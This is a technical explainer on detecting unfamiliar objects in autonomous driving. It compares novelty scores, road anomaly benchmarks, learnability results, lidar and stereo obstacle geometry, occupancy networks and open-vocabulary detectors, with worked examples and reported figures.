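Training a detector on artificial snow doesn't give it a label for a snowplough, but engineers can try to make it flag the plough as unfamiliar. They usually compute a novelty score, which is meant to be higher the less an input resembles the training data, and flag any input that scores above a threshold.

Researchers usually judge a score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random OOD item above a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so many papers also report FPR95, the share of familiar items wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD items. Some papers instead use FPR95 for the share of OOD items accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar items, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

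### Four families of score

The simplest novelty score is one minus the largest softmax probability, $1 - \max_k p_k$. The energy score uses the raw class scores $s_k$ instead:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k}.$$

When one class score is much larger than the rest, the energy is close to minus that score. It therefore keeps the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. Here are both measures for the scores used earlier, including 1, −5 and −6, which give the same softmax output as the auto-rickshaw's scores.

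| Input | Scores (car, pedestrian, bicycle) | One minus largest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car | 8, 1, 0 | 0.12% | −8.00 |
| A mattress | 3, 2.5, 2 | 49.4% | −3.68 |
| An auto-rickshaw | 7, 1, 0 | 0.34% | −7.00 |
| An object with weak evidence for every class | 1, −5, −6 | 0.34% | −1.00 |

Suppose the developers flag anything that scores above 10% on the first measure or has an energy above −5. Both measures flag the mattress, but only energy flags the object in the last row. Neither flags the auto-rickshaw. An energy threshold low enough to flag it would also flag every real car with a top score below about 7, such as a car half hidden behind a van.

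Distance scores use the network's features, the list of numbers $z$ that it computes just before the class scores. For the Mahalanobis distance, engineers calculate the average features $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of the usual variation:

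$$M(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

For example, suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the average in only the first feature scores $2^2/4 = 1$, while one 2 units from the average in only the second scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The second input is much more unusual because that feature rarely varies so much.

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from $z$ to the $k$-th closest training example. It doesn't require each class to form a single cluster around its average, but the system has to store many training features and search through them.

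The fourth approach, outlier exposure, changes the training itself. Developers collect sample outliers, images of things outside the label list, and train the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it receives one. The training loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ is the even distribution over the $K$ classes and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. If the auto-rickshaw were one of the outliers, its loss would be 4.34, compared with a minimum of $\log 3$, or 1.10, and training would push its "car" score down. The developers would need to have thought of auto-rickshaws, or of something similar enough.

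No family of scores is best everywhere. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) reports that leading scores detect complex unfamiliar images well but do unexpectedly badly on simple ones, such as handwritten digits, and on sensor noise. The underlying classifier also matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applied 21 scores to 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained, and found that classification accuracy did not reliably indicate how well the scores detected unfamiliar images.

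### From whole images to boxes and pixels

A score for the whole image is of limited use for driving. A llama that fills 1% of the frame may hardly change the features of the scene, and even a correct alarm doesn't give the planning software the llama's location.

An object detector produces class scores for every box, so the same formulas can give each box a novelty score. This helps only if the detector draws a box around the object, which detectors usually failed to do for the unusual objects in CODA. A segmentation network doesn't depend on boxes because it produces class scores for every pixel. Applying the formulas to each pixel gives a map in which unfamiliar regions should stand out.

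Pixels on the borders of ordinary objects also score as novel. A pixel on the outline of a parked car covers some car and some road, and the network computes the pixel's scores from a surrounding patch that contains both. If "car" and "road" each score 4 and a third class scores 0, the largest probability is about 50% and the energy is −4.70. The thresholds above would flag this pixel along with the mattress. Annotators can't place outlines exactly, so some border pixels are also mislabeled in the training data.

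Distance makes the problem worse. Suppose an object 1 metre wide covers 20 pixels at 100 metres, and scores are unreliable within 3 pixels of an edge. A car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high has about 4% of its pixels in this band at 10 metres and 33% at 100 metres. A box 30 cm wide and 10 cm high, seen from 50 metres, covers only 12 by 4 pixels, all of them in the band. Developers can smooth the map to remove false outlines, but smoothing may also erase the box.

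Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, applied a Mahalanobis score to every pixel of road scenes. They used three segmentation networks trained on the German Cityscapes images and tested them on other images from Germany, the United States and Israel. For each class, they computed the average and covariance of each network's outputs over up to a million correctly classified training pixels. They rejected pixels whose outputs were too far from the average for their predicted class. Rejecting more pixels greatly reduced the error on those that remained, even on datasets the networks had not trained on.

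This supports using the score when the scope widens, but not for finding unseen objects, because the comparison used the same 19 classes throughout. The example safety requirements also allowed the system to reject up to half of the pixels, but the total share doesn't show where the rejected pixels are. A car could probably manage without an answer for half the sky, but not for the outer half of a distant pedestrian.

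### Road anomaly benchmarks

Several public benchmarks test pixel scores on unexpected objects, and they differ in what they count as unknown. Lost and Found, from 2016, contains stereo video of small obstacles placed on German roads. Fishyscapes, from 2019, uses a version of Lost and Found without the objects that belong to Cityscapes classes, and adds Cityscapes scenes with foreign objects pasted in. SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, has an anomaly track and an obstacle track. In the anomaly track, any object from outside the Cityscapes classes counts, wherever it is in the picture. In the obstacle track, any object on the road ahead counts, whether or not its class is known.

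AUROC is a poor measure of pixel-level detection because unknown pixels are rare. Suppose an obstacle covers 2,000 of the 2.1 million pixels in a Cityscapes-sized image, and a score threshold flags 95% of them along with 5% of all other pixels. The AUROC is then at least 90%, but fewer than 2% of the roughly 107,000 flagged pixels belong to the obstacle. Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore report FPR95 and average precision, which penalises false alarms more heavily than AUROC does. SegmentMeIfYouCan also scores whole objects, so that one large anomaly doesn't outweigh many small ones.

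On SegmentMeIfYouCan, the early baseline, maximum softmax probability, had an average precision of about 28% on the anomaly track and 16% on the obstacle track. On the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, it had about 2%. By 2024 the leading methods exceeded 90% on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. Many of them score whole regions instead of separate pixels, which reduces errors at object borders, and many train on street scenes with objects pasted in from COCO. COCO has labels for several large animals, so a network trained this way may have learned to flag a zebra from examples of zebras. A high score on such an animal doesn't show how the network would respond to a kind of object absent from its training data.

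Most research has focused on cameras. STU, short for "Spotting the Unexpected", extended this kind of test to lidar in 2025, with labels for unexpected objects in both three-dimensional scans and camera images. Distance poses a different problem for lidar than for cameras, because a small object far away may return only a few laser points.

### When familiar images change too

In most tests of novelty scores, the familiar classes appear in clean photographs, so the only novelty to detect is a new class. On a real road, a llama may appear in fog, which also makes every car look different from the training images.

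Lee, Yang and colleagues tested this combination in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (March 2026) by applying ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at the highest severity to both familiar and unfamiliar images. One set of tests used a classifier trained on ImageNet, and the other used one trained on CIFAR-100. Each set used five collections of unfamiliar images, and half the images in every batch were unfamiliar. The table shows average AUROC.

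| Score | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.9% | 72.8% | 75.3% | 61.6% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% | 76.8% | 64.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.9% | 37.8% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 80.6% | 26.3% | 70.0% | 59.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 50.7% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| DART, the proposed remedy | 96.1% | 89.1% | 89.8% | 77.7% |

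Relative Mahalanobis corrects the distance for features common to all classes. It was the best of the older scores in this table on clean ImageNet images but fell to chance on corrupted ones. The ordinary Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores fell well below chance, so they usually rated a corrupted familiar image as more novel than a corrupted unfamiliar one. All three scores compare new images with stored features from clean training images, and Lee and colleagues suggest that these features no longer match the incoming images. On CIFAR-100, however, all three stayed above chance and did about as well as the energy score.

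DART doesn't use stored training features. It processes images in batches and keeps two running averages of their features, one for images it has classified as familiar and one for those it has classified as unfamiliar. For the first batch, it makes this division by maximum softmax probability, with an automatically chosen threshold. If $d_F$ is an image's distance from the familiar average and $d_N$ its distance from the unfamiliar one, its novelty is

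$$\frac{d_F}{d_F + d_N}.$$

An image three times as far from the familiar average as from the unfamiliar one scores 0.75. DART uses this score to split the new batch into familiar and unfamiliar images, leaves out extreme cases and moves each average slightly towards its new members, so both averages can follow a change such as thickening fog. It repeats the calculation at several layers of the network because blur and noise damage different layers. It also regularly checks whether the two averages have swapped places.

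DART depends on receiving enough unfamiliar images that resemble one another. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five unfamiliar collections in one stream, the AUROC fell to 68.1%. They report that DART still works with 1% unfamiliar images if the averages have settled early, but the share would be far lower on most roads. Since the threshold divides every batch in two, a long drive without any unknown objects could lead DART to treat slightly unusual ordinary scenes as novel. Another adaptive method, OODD, had a higher AUROC than DART on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, at 83.6%. The shifts were all artificial corruptions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a car moves to another country.

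Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) look at changes beyond image corruption in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*. They built three harder test sets because scores on the usual ones had almost stopped improving. Two of the new sets include covariate shift, and one of those two uses data from real applications. Recent methods based on CLIP, which learns from captioned web images, struggled to varying degrees on all three, and none was consistently best.

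Jaziri and colleagues found that the scores of altered images and new classes overlap. They also prove that no single score can always tell such shifts apart if different images can share the same value. Suppose some images scoring 0.3 show foggy streets and others show llamas. Replacing some of these foggy streets with more of these llamas changes the distribution of images but not the distribution of scores, so a test that uses only the score can't detect the change. The researchers' method therefore records several measurements while a generative model removes noise from the image in stages.

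### When detection can be learned at all

A developer might hope that with enough familiar data, some algorithm would learn to recognise everything else. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 work on whether this is possible. In their setting, an algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ familiar examples and none from outside. Each possible world $D$ pairs a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable for a set of worlds if, in every one of them,

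$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0.$$

$R_D$ is the average loss from errors, and $H$ is the set of detectors the design allows. As the sample grows, the algorithm's average loss must approach that of the best detector in $H$, at a rate that holds in every world considered.

If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, it is impossible in general to learn the best way to tell them apart from familiar examples alone. Suppose a wall hides all of a vehicle except a headlamp, which could belong to a car, which is familiar, or an auto-rickshaw, which is not. The best answer depends on how common auto-rickshaws are in that area, which can't be learned from a sample of familiar cars.

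Removing the overlap between familiar and new inputs doesn't guarantee that detection can be learned either. An object missing from the sample could be a rare but familiar type of car, or it could be something new. The algorithm may receive the same sample in both cases, so it must give the same answer, and in one case it will be wrong. With a finite number of possible inputs, the algorithm could eventually see every familiar one and reject the rest. For ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The set of digital photographs is finite, but the number of possible Cityscapes-sized colour images has about 15 million digits.

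Fang and colleagues also find that detection is possible under some conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers should choose methods for particular situations rather than expect one method to work everywhere.

In their reply, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition so that the number of examples needed may vary from world to world. Even then, lack of overlap alone doesn't make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. But detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than a fixed distance $\tau$ apart. The algorithm can then accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar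 ones as the sample grows. This is essentially a nearest-neighbour score with $\tau$ as its threshold. If the familiar region also has a limited size, a fixed number of examples is enough for every world in the set.

That number can be enormous. Covering a square 10 units wide with cells 1 unit wide takes 100 cells, and covering a 100-dimensional cube of the same width takes $10^{100}$. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, which may partly explain why detection works as well as it does. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties. The auto-rickshaw breaks the separation condition if its features in the network fall among those of the cars.

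### Whether the scores measure novelty

Standard scores miss some unknown objects that a person could easily tell from everything in the training set. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025; a different team from the makers of CODA) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these scores don't measure novelty. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, while softmax and energy scores reflect the network's confidence in its choice among known labels. Neither kind directly measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and training a classifier only on known classes does not reward learning features that would reveal this.

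In one study, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given images of dogs. It had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so it produced similar features for both, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. The study also tested larger networks trained on ImageNet, using an "oracle", a simple classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No practical detector has that advantage, yet even the oracle couldn't fully separate the two groups on difficult test sets, because the features lacked some of the information needed to do so.

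The features often contained useful information, but the score gave too much weight to irrelevant features. Choosing the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, choosing them required samples of the unfamiliar images, and directions that worked for one collection often made detection worse on another.

Uncertainty about labels causes other errors. A familiar photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a mug, all valid ImageNet labels, so the network's confidence is divided among them. The AUROC for distinguishing familiar photographs with several valid labels from a set of new classes was only about 60%. Networks can also assign high confidence to unfamiliar images. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, methods based on the class outputs also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar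 ones on average across 14 networks.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes, but on a CIFAR-10 classifier it cut accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. A car maker would be paying for better llama detection with worse recognition of familiar cars in unusual conditions.
- An extra "anything else" class worked only when the test objects resembled the training outliers. A network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers, recognised bottles and cans as something else but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
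- Methods that estimate how uncertain a model is about its own weights become less useful with more data. With unlimited familiar data that uncertainty disappears, although unfamiliar objects still exist.
- Larger models helped slowly. Even a very large one pretrained on web-scale data had more than 5 percentage points of error that no score based on its features could remove on a difficult test set.

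Models that estimate the probability of each image have a similar problem. Suppose that familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data rates inputs as more novel the further they are from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, rates larger numbers as more novel and achieves about 92%. The wrong model does better because the unfamiliar inputs happen to have a higher mean, which could not have been learned from the familiar data.

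These arguments rule out a guarantee, but the scores can still be useful. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 87% on clean ImageNet tests. A warning about an ambiguous familiar image may also be useful for safety, since Guérin and colleagues showed that a model can be wrong about familiar inputs too. A warning about the desk photograph is a false alarm only if the purpose is to detect new distributions rather than likely mistakes.

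DART partly makes up for the missing information by looking for the useful direction in images that arrive during operation. It can do this only after some unfamiliar images have arrived, so it doesn't help with the first one.

Some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a detector for unfamiliar documents that had an AUROC of 32.6%. The test treated memos as unknown, although both the model's training data and the detector's store of familiar examples included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. An audit of 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets flagged only one pair, which is hard for other reasons, so this mistake doesn't seem widespread. Even in corrected tests, a classifier given labelled examples of both groups separated them better than any detector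 fitted only to familiar data, which agrees with the oracle results of Li and colleagues.

### Unknown classes that a model has seen before

Many vision systems now start from a network pretrained on a very large collection of images, and the developers train only a small final part on their own classes. An object can therefore be absent from the developers' data and label list but common in the pretraining data. For example, a pretraining set of web images almost certainly includes llamas.

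Researchers have had to redefine "unknown" for vision-language models. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), an input is OOD for a CLIP-based detector if it belongs to none of the classes the user names, regardless of what was in the pretraining data. *OODBench* (2026) argues that OOD can no longer be defined as absence from the training classes for models that learn from images and text together.

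Pretraining can make an "unknown" class either easier or harder to detect. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained only their last layer to classify CIFAR-10, and used other ImageNet classes as unknowns. They compared pretraining with class labels to a method called MoCo v2, which learns from images without labels. Both versions of ResNet-50 classified CIFAR-10 with about 90% accuracy. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability was very different:

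| Unknown images | Pretrained with labels | Pretrained without labels (MoCo v2) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ImageNet classes, similar to the pretraining data | 95.8% | 69.4% |
| Low-resolution scenes, unlike the pretraining data | 90.3% | 87.6% |

Miyai and colleagues explain that pretraining with labels gathers each class into a compact group, so a class the network has seen before tends to stay apart from the new task's classes. Pretraining without labels leaves the images of one class more scattered, and some fall among the new task's classes. To address this, they apply a nearest-neighbour score directly to the pretrained features and ignore the boundaries learned for the new task. They report that CLIP has the same weakness.

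*Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports more favorable results for CLIP. It compared 25 pretrained networks and found that large CLIP models were robust detectors without further training. CLIP models with higher classification accuracy were also better at detection, which was not the case for the ResNet-50 versions above. However, adding outlier exposure can harm such a model. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) used 15 million of CLIP's own pretraining images as the outliers, and suggests that training the model to separate these from the known classes damaged what it had learned.

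Because of the overlap with pretraining data, a high score may partly reflect the model recognising the supposedly unknown object. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) warns that methods using negative phrases, such as "not a car", may identify the test classes outright rather than infer that they are unfamiliar. It recommends specialised test images, such as tissue slides and satellite pictures, which are less likely to overlap with the pretraining data. Models also have trouble with images that aren't specialised. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tested 37 vision-language models and variants and found widespread difficulty in recognising OOD concepts.

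Training a car's vision model on web images of llamas helps the car when it meets one. But a road test with llamas then overestimates how well the car would detect an object that was missing from those images. The anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan may have this problem because its pictures come from the web, and a model may have trained on the same photographs used to test it.

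## Detecting obstacles without naming their class

A car can avoid a mattress in its lane without identifying it, if its software detects that something solid is there. Some engineers therefore look for obstacles directly, without relying on class labels or novelty scores. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025), which covers automated trains, argues that simple, fast driving decisions depend on whether an obstacle is present, not on what it is. The software of the autonomous forklift described in *ADAPT* (2025) groups lidar points into clusters, treats each cluster as a potential obstacle, and stops the forklift if one is in the way.

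### Measuring what stands above the road

A stereo camera takes two images from slightly different positions, and a nearby object shifts more between them than a distant one. If the lenses are a distance $b$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, an object that shifts by $d$ pixels is at distance $Z = fb/d$. On a flat road, the distance increases from the bottom of the image upwards. An upright object interrupts this pattern because all of it is at about the same distance.

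At long range the interruption is very small. Suppose $f$ is 2,000 pixels, $b$ is 30 cm and the cameras are 1.5 metres above the road. A box 20 cm high at 100 metres covers four rows of pixels and hides the road behind it as far as 115 metres. The top of the box shifts by 6 pixels between the images and the road just visible over it by 5.2, so the software has to detect a difference of 0.8 pixels.

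Lidar measures distance directly by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. Ming, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *LOGOS*, turn these measurements into obstacles in four steps:

1. Divide the area into overlapping squares, 4 metres wide on city roads, and fit a small plane to the lidar points in each. Skip squares with too few points.
2. Discard any plane that doesn't join smoothly to its neighbours, because it probably lies on an obstacle.
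3. Calculate each point's height above the remaining planes, giving more weight to nearby ones. Measure at right angles to the surface, so that a hill doesn't count as an obstacle.
4. Label a point as a raised obstacle if it is more than 5 cm above the surface and as a hole if it is more than 5 cm below. Everything else is road.

If plane $j$ has centre $g_j$, perpendicular direction $n_j$ and weight $w_j$, the height of point $p$ is

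$$h(p) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(p-g_j)^{\top} n_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

This procedure doesn't depend on a list of objects, so it can detect a brick and a toy equally well if they have the same shape. But the threshold has to be higher than the natural bumps in the road. Ming and colleagues raise it to 15 cm for a mine, so a 10 cm rock there would count as ground.

The F1 score combines the share of obstacle points found with the share of detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The method's F1 score was 0.966 on flat city roads, but that test included kerbs and pavements. For small raised obstacles in the middle of the driving area, it scored 0.676, compared with 0.593 for the best competing method.

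### How many lidar beams strike a small object

A car travelling at 120 km/h needs about 96 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Its lidar should therefore detect an obstacle at roughly 100 metres. If neighbouring beams are separated vertically by an angle $\alpha$, in radians, the average number that strike an upright object of height $H$ at distance $R$ is

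$$n = \frac{H}{R\,\alpha}.$$

With a vertical resolution of 0.1 degrees, the beams are 17.5 cm apart at 100 metres. One beam therefore always hits an object 20 cm high, and a second hits it about 15% of the time.

| Vertical resolution | Beams on a 20 cm object at 100 m | At 50 m | At 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 1.15 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.2° | 0.57 | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| 0.4° | 0.29 | 0.57 | 1.15 |

An average of 0.57 means a single scan misses the object 43% of the time. Even the 0.1-degree lidar may not be good enough with a 5 cm height threshold, because only the top 15 cm of the object then counts, and a beam hits that part in 86% of scans.

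The software also needs to know where the road is. For a lidar mounted 2 metres up, the beam that meets the road at 100 metres and the next one above it land almost 10 metres apart, so many of the 4-metre squares at that distance would contain no road points. On sloping ground, beams can hit the surface early and leave the road beyond unmeasured, as in one scene in *Categorized Grid and Unknown Space Causes for LiDAR-based Dynamic Occupancy Grids* (2024).

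Repeated scans help because the car moves between them, so the beams strike at slightly different heights each time. But at 120 km/h and ten scans a second, each extra scan leaves the car 3.3 metres less in which to stop.

This kind of geometry predicts real performance fairly well. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) used a similar formula to calculate that a low-resolution lidar would reliably detect a reflective strip 5 cm wide up to 3.6 metres away, and measurements closely matched this result. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) compared roadside lidars and found that detection was strongly associated with the number of beams and their vertical distribution. Sparse points impaired detection most for small and slender objects.

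Radar works in darkness and bad weather, and it measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. However, it detects only sufficiently large obstacles and may overlook rocks, baskets or even children, according to the survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). Some systems at level crossings solve part of the problem by recording the empty crossing and detecting anything that differs from it, but a moving car has no recording of the empty scene from exactly the same position.

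### Occupancy networks

An occupancy network is a neural network that divides the space around a car into small cubes called voxels and estimates the probability that each one is filled. It can combine several sensors or work from cameras alone. The camera-only network in *ODG* (2025) processes about 20 frames a second, which is fast enough for driving.

Some of these networks also assign a class to each filled voxel. The benchmark *Occ3D* (2023) labels the voxels of objects outside its class list as "occupied" but "unknown". Its examples include a dustbin, a shopping cart and a flying banner.

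Developers can train an occupancy network without human labels by using lidar reflections, an approach that *TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work. If a pulse comes back from a point 30 metres away, the space between the sensor and that point must be empty, and a short stretch just behind the point counts as filled. This rule applies to a sofa in the same way as to a car. *UnO* (2024) used this method to train a network that detected relatively rare objects such as construction equipment. The network's main failures came from the limited range and noise of the lidar that supplied the labels.

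The trained network can still miss an unfamiliar shape because it must estimate from incomplete data which voxels are filled, and it relies on what similar data corresponded to in training. Suppose that in training, 99 out of 100 faint patterns of points low over the road came from stray reflections and one came from a real object. The estimate that minimises the training loss is then a 1% chance that the space is filled, and software with a 50% threshold treats it as empty. That estimate would be reasonable on the training roads but dangerous on a road where a lorry has just shed a load of bricks.

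Such errors have little effect on a score for the whole scene. In *AerialOcc* (2026), which predicts occupancy from the air, roads, pavements and buildings make up about 71% of the labelled volume and pedestrians 0.02%. The overall overlap with the true occupancy was 69%, but the average over individual classes was 30% and the figure for pedestrians was 7%. The class figures also penalise wrong labels, so they don't show how often the network marked space occupied by a pedestrian as empty.

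Voxel size and grid range also limit detection. *Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a version of Occ3D whose grid has voxels 40 cm wide and extends 40 metres in each direction. A cube 20 cm wide fills an eighth of one voxel, and an object 100 metres away is outside the grid.

The road surface fills space just as obstacles do, so the software still has to separate surfaces the car can drive on from things that block it. This reintroduces a small classification problem. *OneOcc* (2025), a system for legged robots, correctly inferred that space was occupied in an unfamiliar environment but labelled large areas of vegetation as pavement, so a planner that relied on the label might walk the robot into a bush.

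Sykora and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi use geometry to make this distinction. One method fits planes to lidar points, and another estimates distance and surface direction from a camera image. Their system uses the lidar result by default and switches to the camera result when the lidar result is unreliable and the camera result is more reliable. This helps with objects too low for the lidar to separate from the road. On STU, the lidar and camera dataset of unexpected road objects, lidar alone had a recall of 62.8%, the camera method 76.3% and the combination 79.9%.

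They then used such results from another dataset to train an occupancy network, which had a recall of 71.3% on STU. The two tests differ somewhat, so the drop from 79.9% may not be due entirely to learning. *OccProphet* (2025), which predicts future occupancy, also performed worse on datasets it had not trained on. Occupancy networks don't need a fixed list of classes, but their performance can still drop in a new place.

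Adding a novelty score to an occupancy network has not worked well so far. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, tried this with a camera-based network, and the score's AUROC was 65.5% and 47.9% on two datasets with artificial objects and 65.4% on real ones. The network may still have marked the objects' voxels as filled without recognising them as unusual, which could be enough for braking.

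### Matching image regions to words

An open-vocabulary detector takes a text prompt along with the image and looks for whatever the prompt describes. Training on captioned and labelled images teaches it to turn a region of an image and a matching phrase into similar lists of numbers. If $v$ represents a region and $t$ a phrase, a common score is the cosine similarity,

$$s = \frac{v^{\top} t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}.$$

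The detector draws a box if the score is above a threshold. A developer can search for llamas by adding the word "llama", without retraining the detector. The developer can also try a general phrase such as "object on the street" to search for objects nobody has thought of.

In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested such phrases on 179 images from Lost and Found, each with one labelled obstacle. They set a low score threshold of 0.1 and used Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector that takes no prompt, for comparison.

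| Detector | Prompt | Obstacles found | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | "object on the street" | 162 (91%) | 11.4 |
| Grounding DINO | "obstacle on the street" | 118 (66%) | 8.7 |
| YOLO-World | "object on the street" | 133 (74%) | 1.1 |
| YOLO-World | "obstacle on the street" | 9 (5%) | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | None | 37 (21%) | 3.8 |

The best open-vocabulary results are far better than the conventional detector's, but changing one word in the prompt cut YOLO-World's detections from 133 to 9, even though the two prompts mean nearly the same thing to a person. A safety engineer would have to test the exact wording and repeat the tests after every change. Mütze and colleagues also edited artificial objects into the scenes and found that an object's location affected detection more than its type did.

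The false-detection figures are probably too high, because some objects in the images have no label. The detection rates may be too high for distant obstacles, because every labelled object covered at least 3,000 pixels, while the 20 cm box in the stereo example would cover about 16 pixels.

*UNCOVER* (Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues, 2024) tested the same two open-vocabulary detectors on the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, using lists of possible objects generated by a language model as prompts. Grounding DINO found 74% of the obstacles and YOLO-World found 34%. YOLO-World's false-positive rate was about seven times Grounding DINO's, the reverse of the earlier ranking. *UNCOVER* counted only errors on the road itself and used different prompts from the earlier study, so neither study gives a false-detection rate that would hold for another system.

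Naming the object in the prompt doesn't guarantee detection either. Sykora and colleagues inspected the STU scenes and added the names of the unexpected objects to the prompts. Two systems based on open-vocabulary detectors still had recalls of 57.2% and 55.2%, below all three geometric methods. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained an occupancy network on each method's output. The network trained on one text-prompted system's output reached 68.8%, compared with 71.3% for the one trained on geometry.

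*OV3D-Bench* (2026) criticises a common test of open-vocabulary 3D object detectors. The test gives the detector a list of the classes present in each image, which a car on the road would not have, and this hides most false detections. When the benchmark instead prompts for every class on every image, detectors have less trouble locating objects than naming them.

Open-vocabulary camera models and lidar detectors can make up for each other's failures. In examples from *FOMO-3D* (2026), an open-vocabulary camera model found traffic cones and construction workers that a lidar-only detector missed. But the camera model also reported many barriers that weren't there and missed most of the real ones, so the developers stopped prompting it for barriers.

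These models can fail on ordinary objects when the viewpoint changes. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), Grounding DINO found 218 of 86,558 objects when prompted with all 80 classes at once. The model with the highest recall made 21,408 correct detections and 47,058 false ones.

### Speed and general vision-language models

Schmarje and colleagues report that Grounding DINO is too slow for real-time use in a car, while YOLO-World is fast enough. Their detector, UNCOVER, runs at 26 frames a second, compared with about 3 for the two methods they tested that score every pixel. It takes no text prompt and learns to estimate how much of each box's area contains objects of any kind. Its training images combine street scenes with pictures of many other things. UNCOVER found 59% of the Fishyscapes obstacles, fewer than Grounding DINO.

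A general vision-language model can answer a question about a whole scene instead of drawing boxes. It converts image patches into the same kind of numerical units as words and processes them together with a written question. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B was given five video frames spanning five seconds and asked whether the scene was normal or an anomaly. An unoptimised version took about 25 seconds per frame on a powerful desktop graphics card. With faster software, the model answered in about half a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres.

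The model flagged 51 of 66 video windows that contained a hazard (77%), but also 84 of 180 normal ones (47%). Compressing its numbers to 4 bits by one common method made it miss 59 of the 66 hazards. The clips came from practice material for the British driving theory test, where many hazards involve ordinary road users, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model detects objects missing from a driving dataset. Runwal and colleagues intend the model to run alongside the main driving software, and they say it must not be the only safety layer until its recall reaches their 90% target.

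### Movement, harmlessness and traffic rules

Class-free detection can locate an object and often measure its speed. The lidar in *AevaScenes* (2026) measures the speed of each point towards or away from the sensor, which helps to separate moving objects from the background at distances where only about 14 points land on each object. But a deer standing at the roadside and a cardboard box both have a speed of zero, and without classifying the deer as an animal, the software has no basis for slowing down before it moves.

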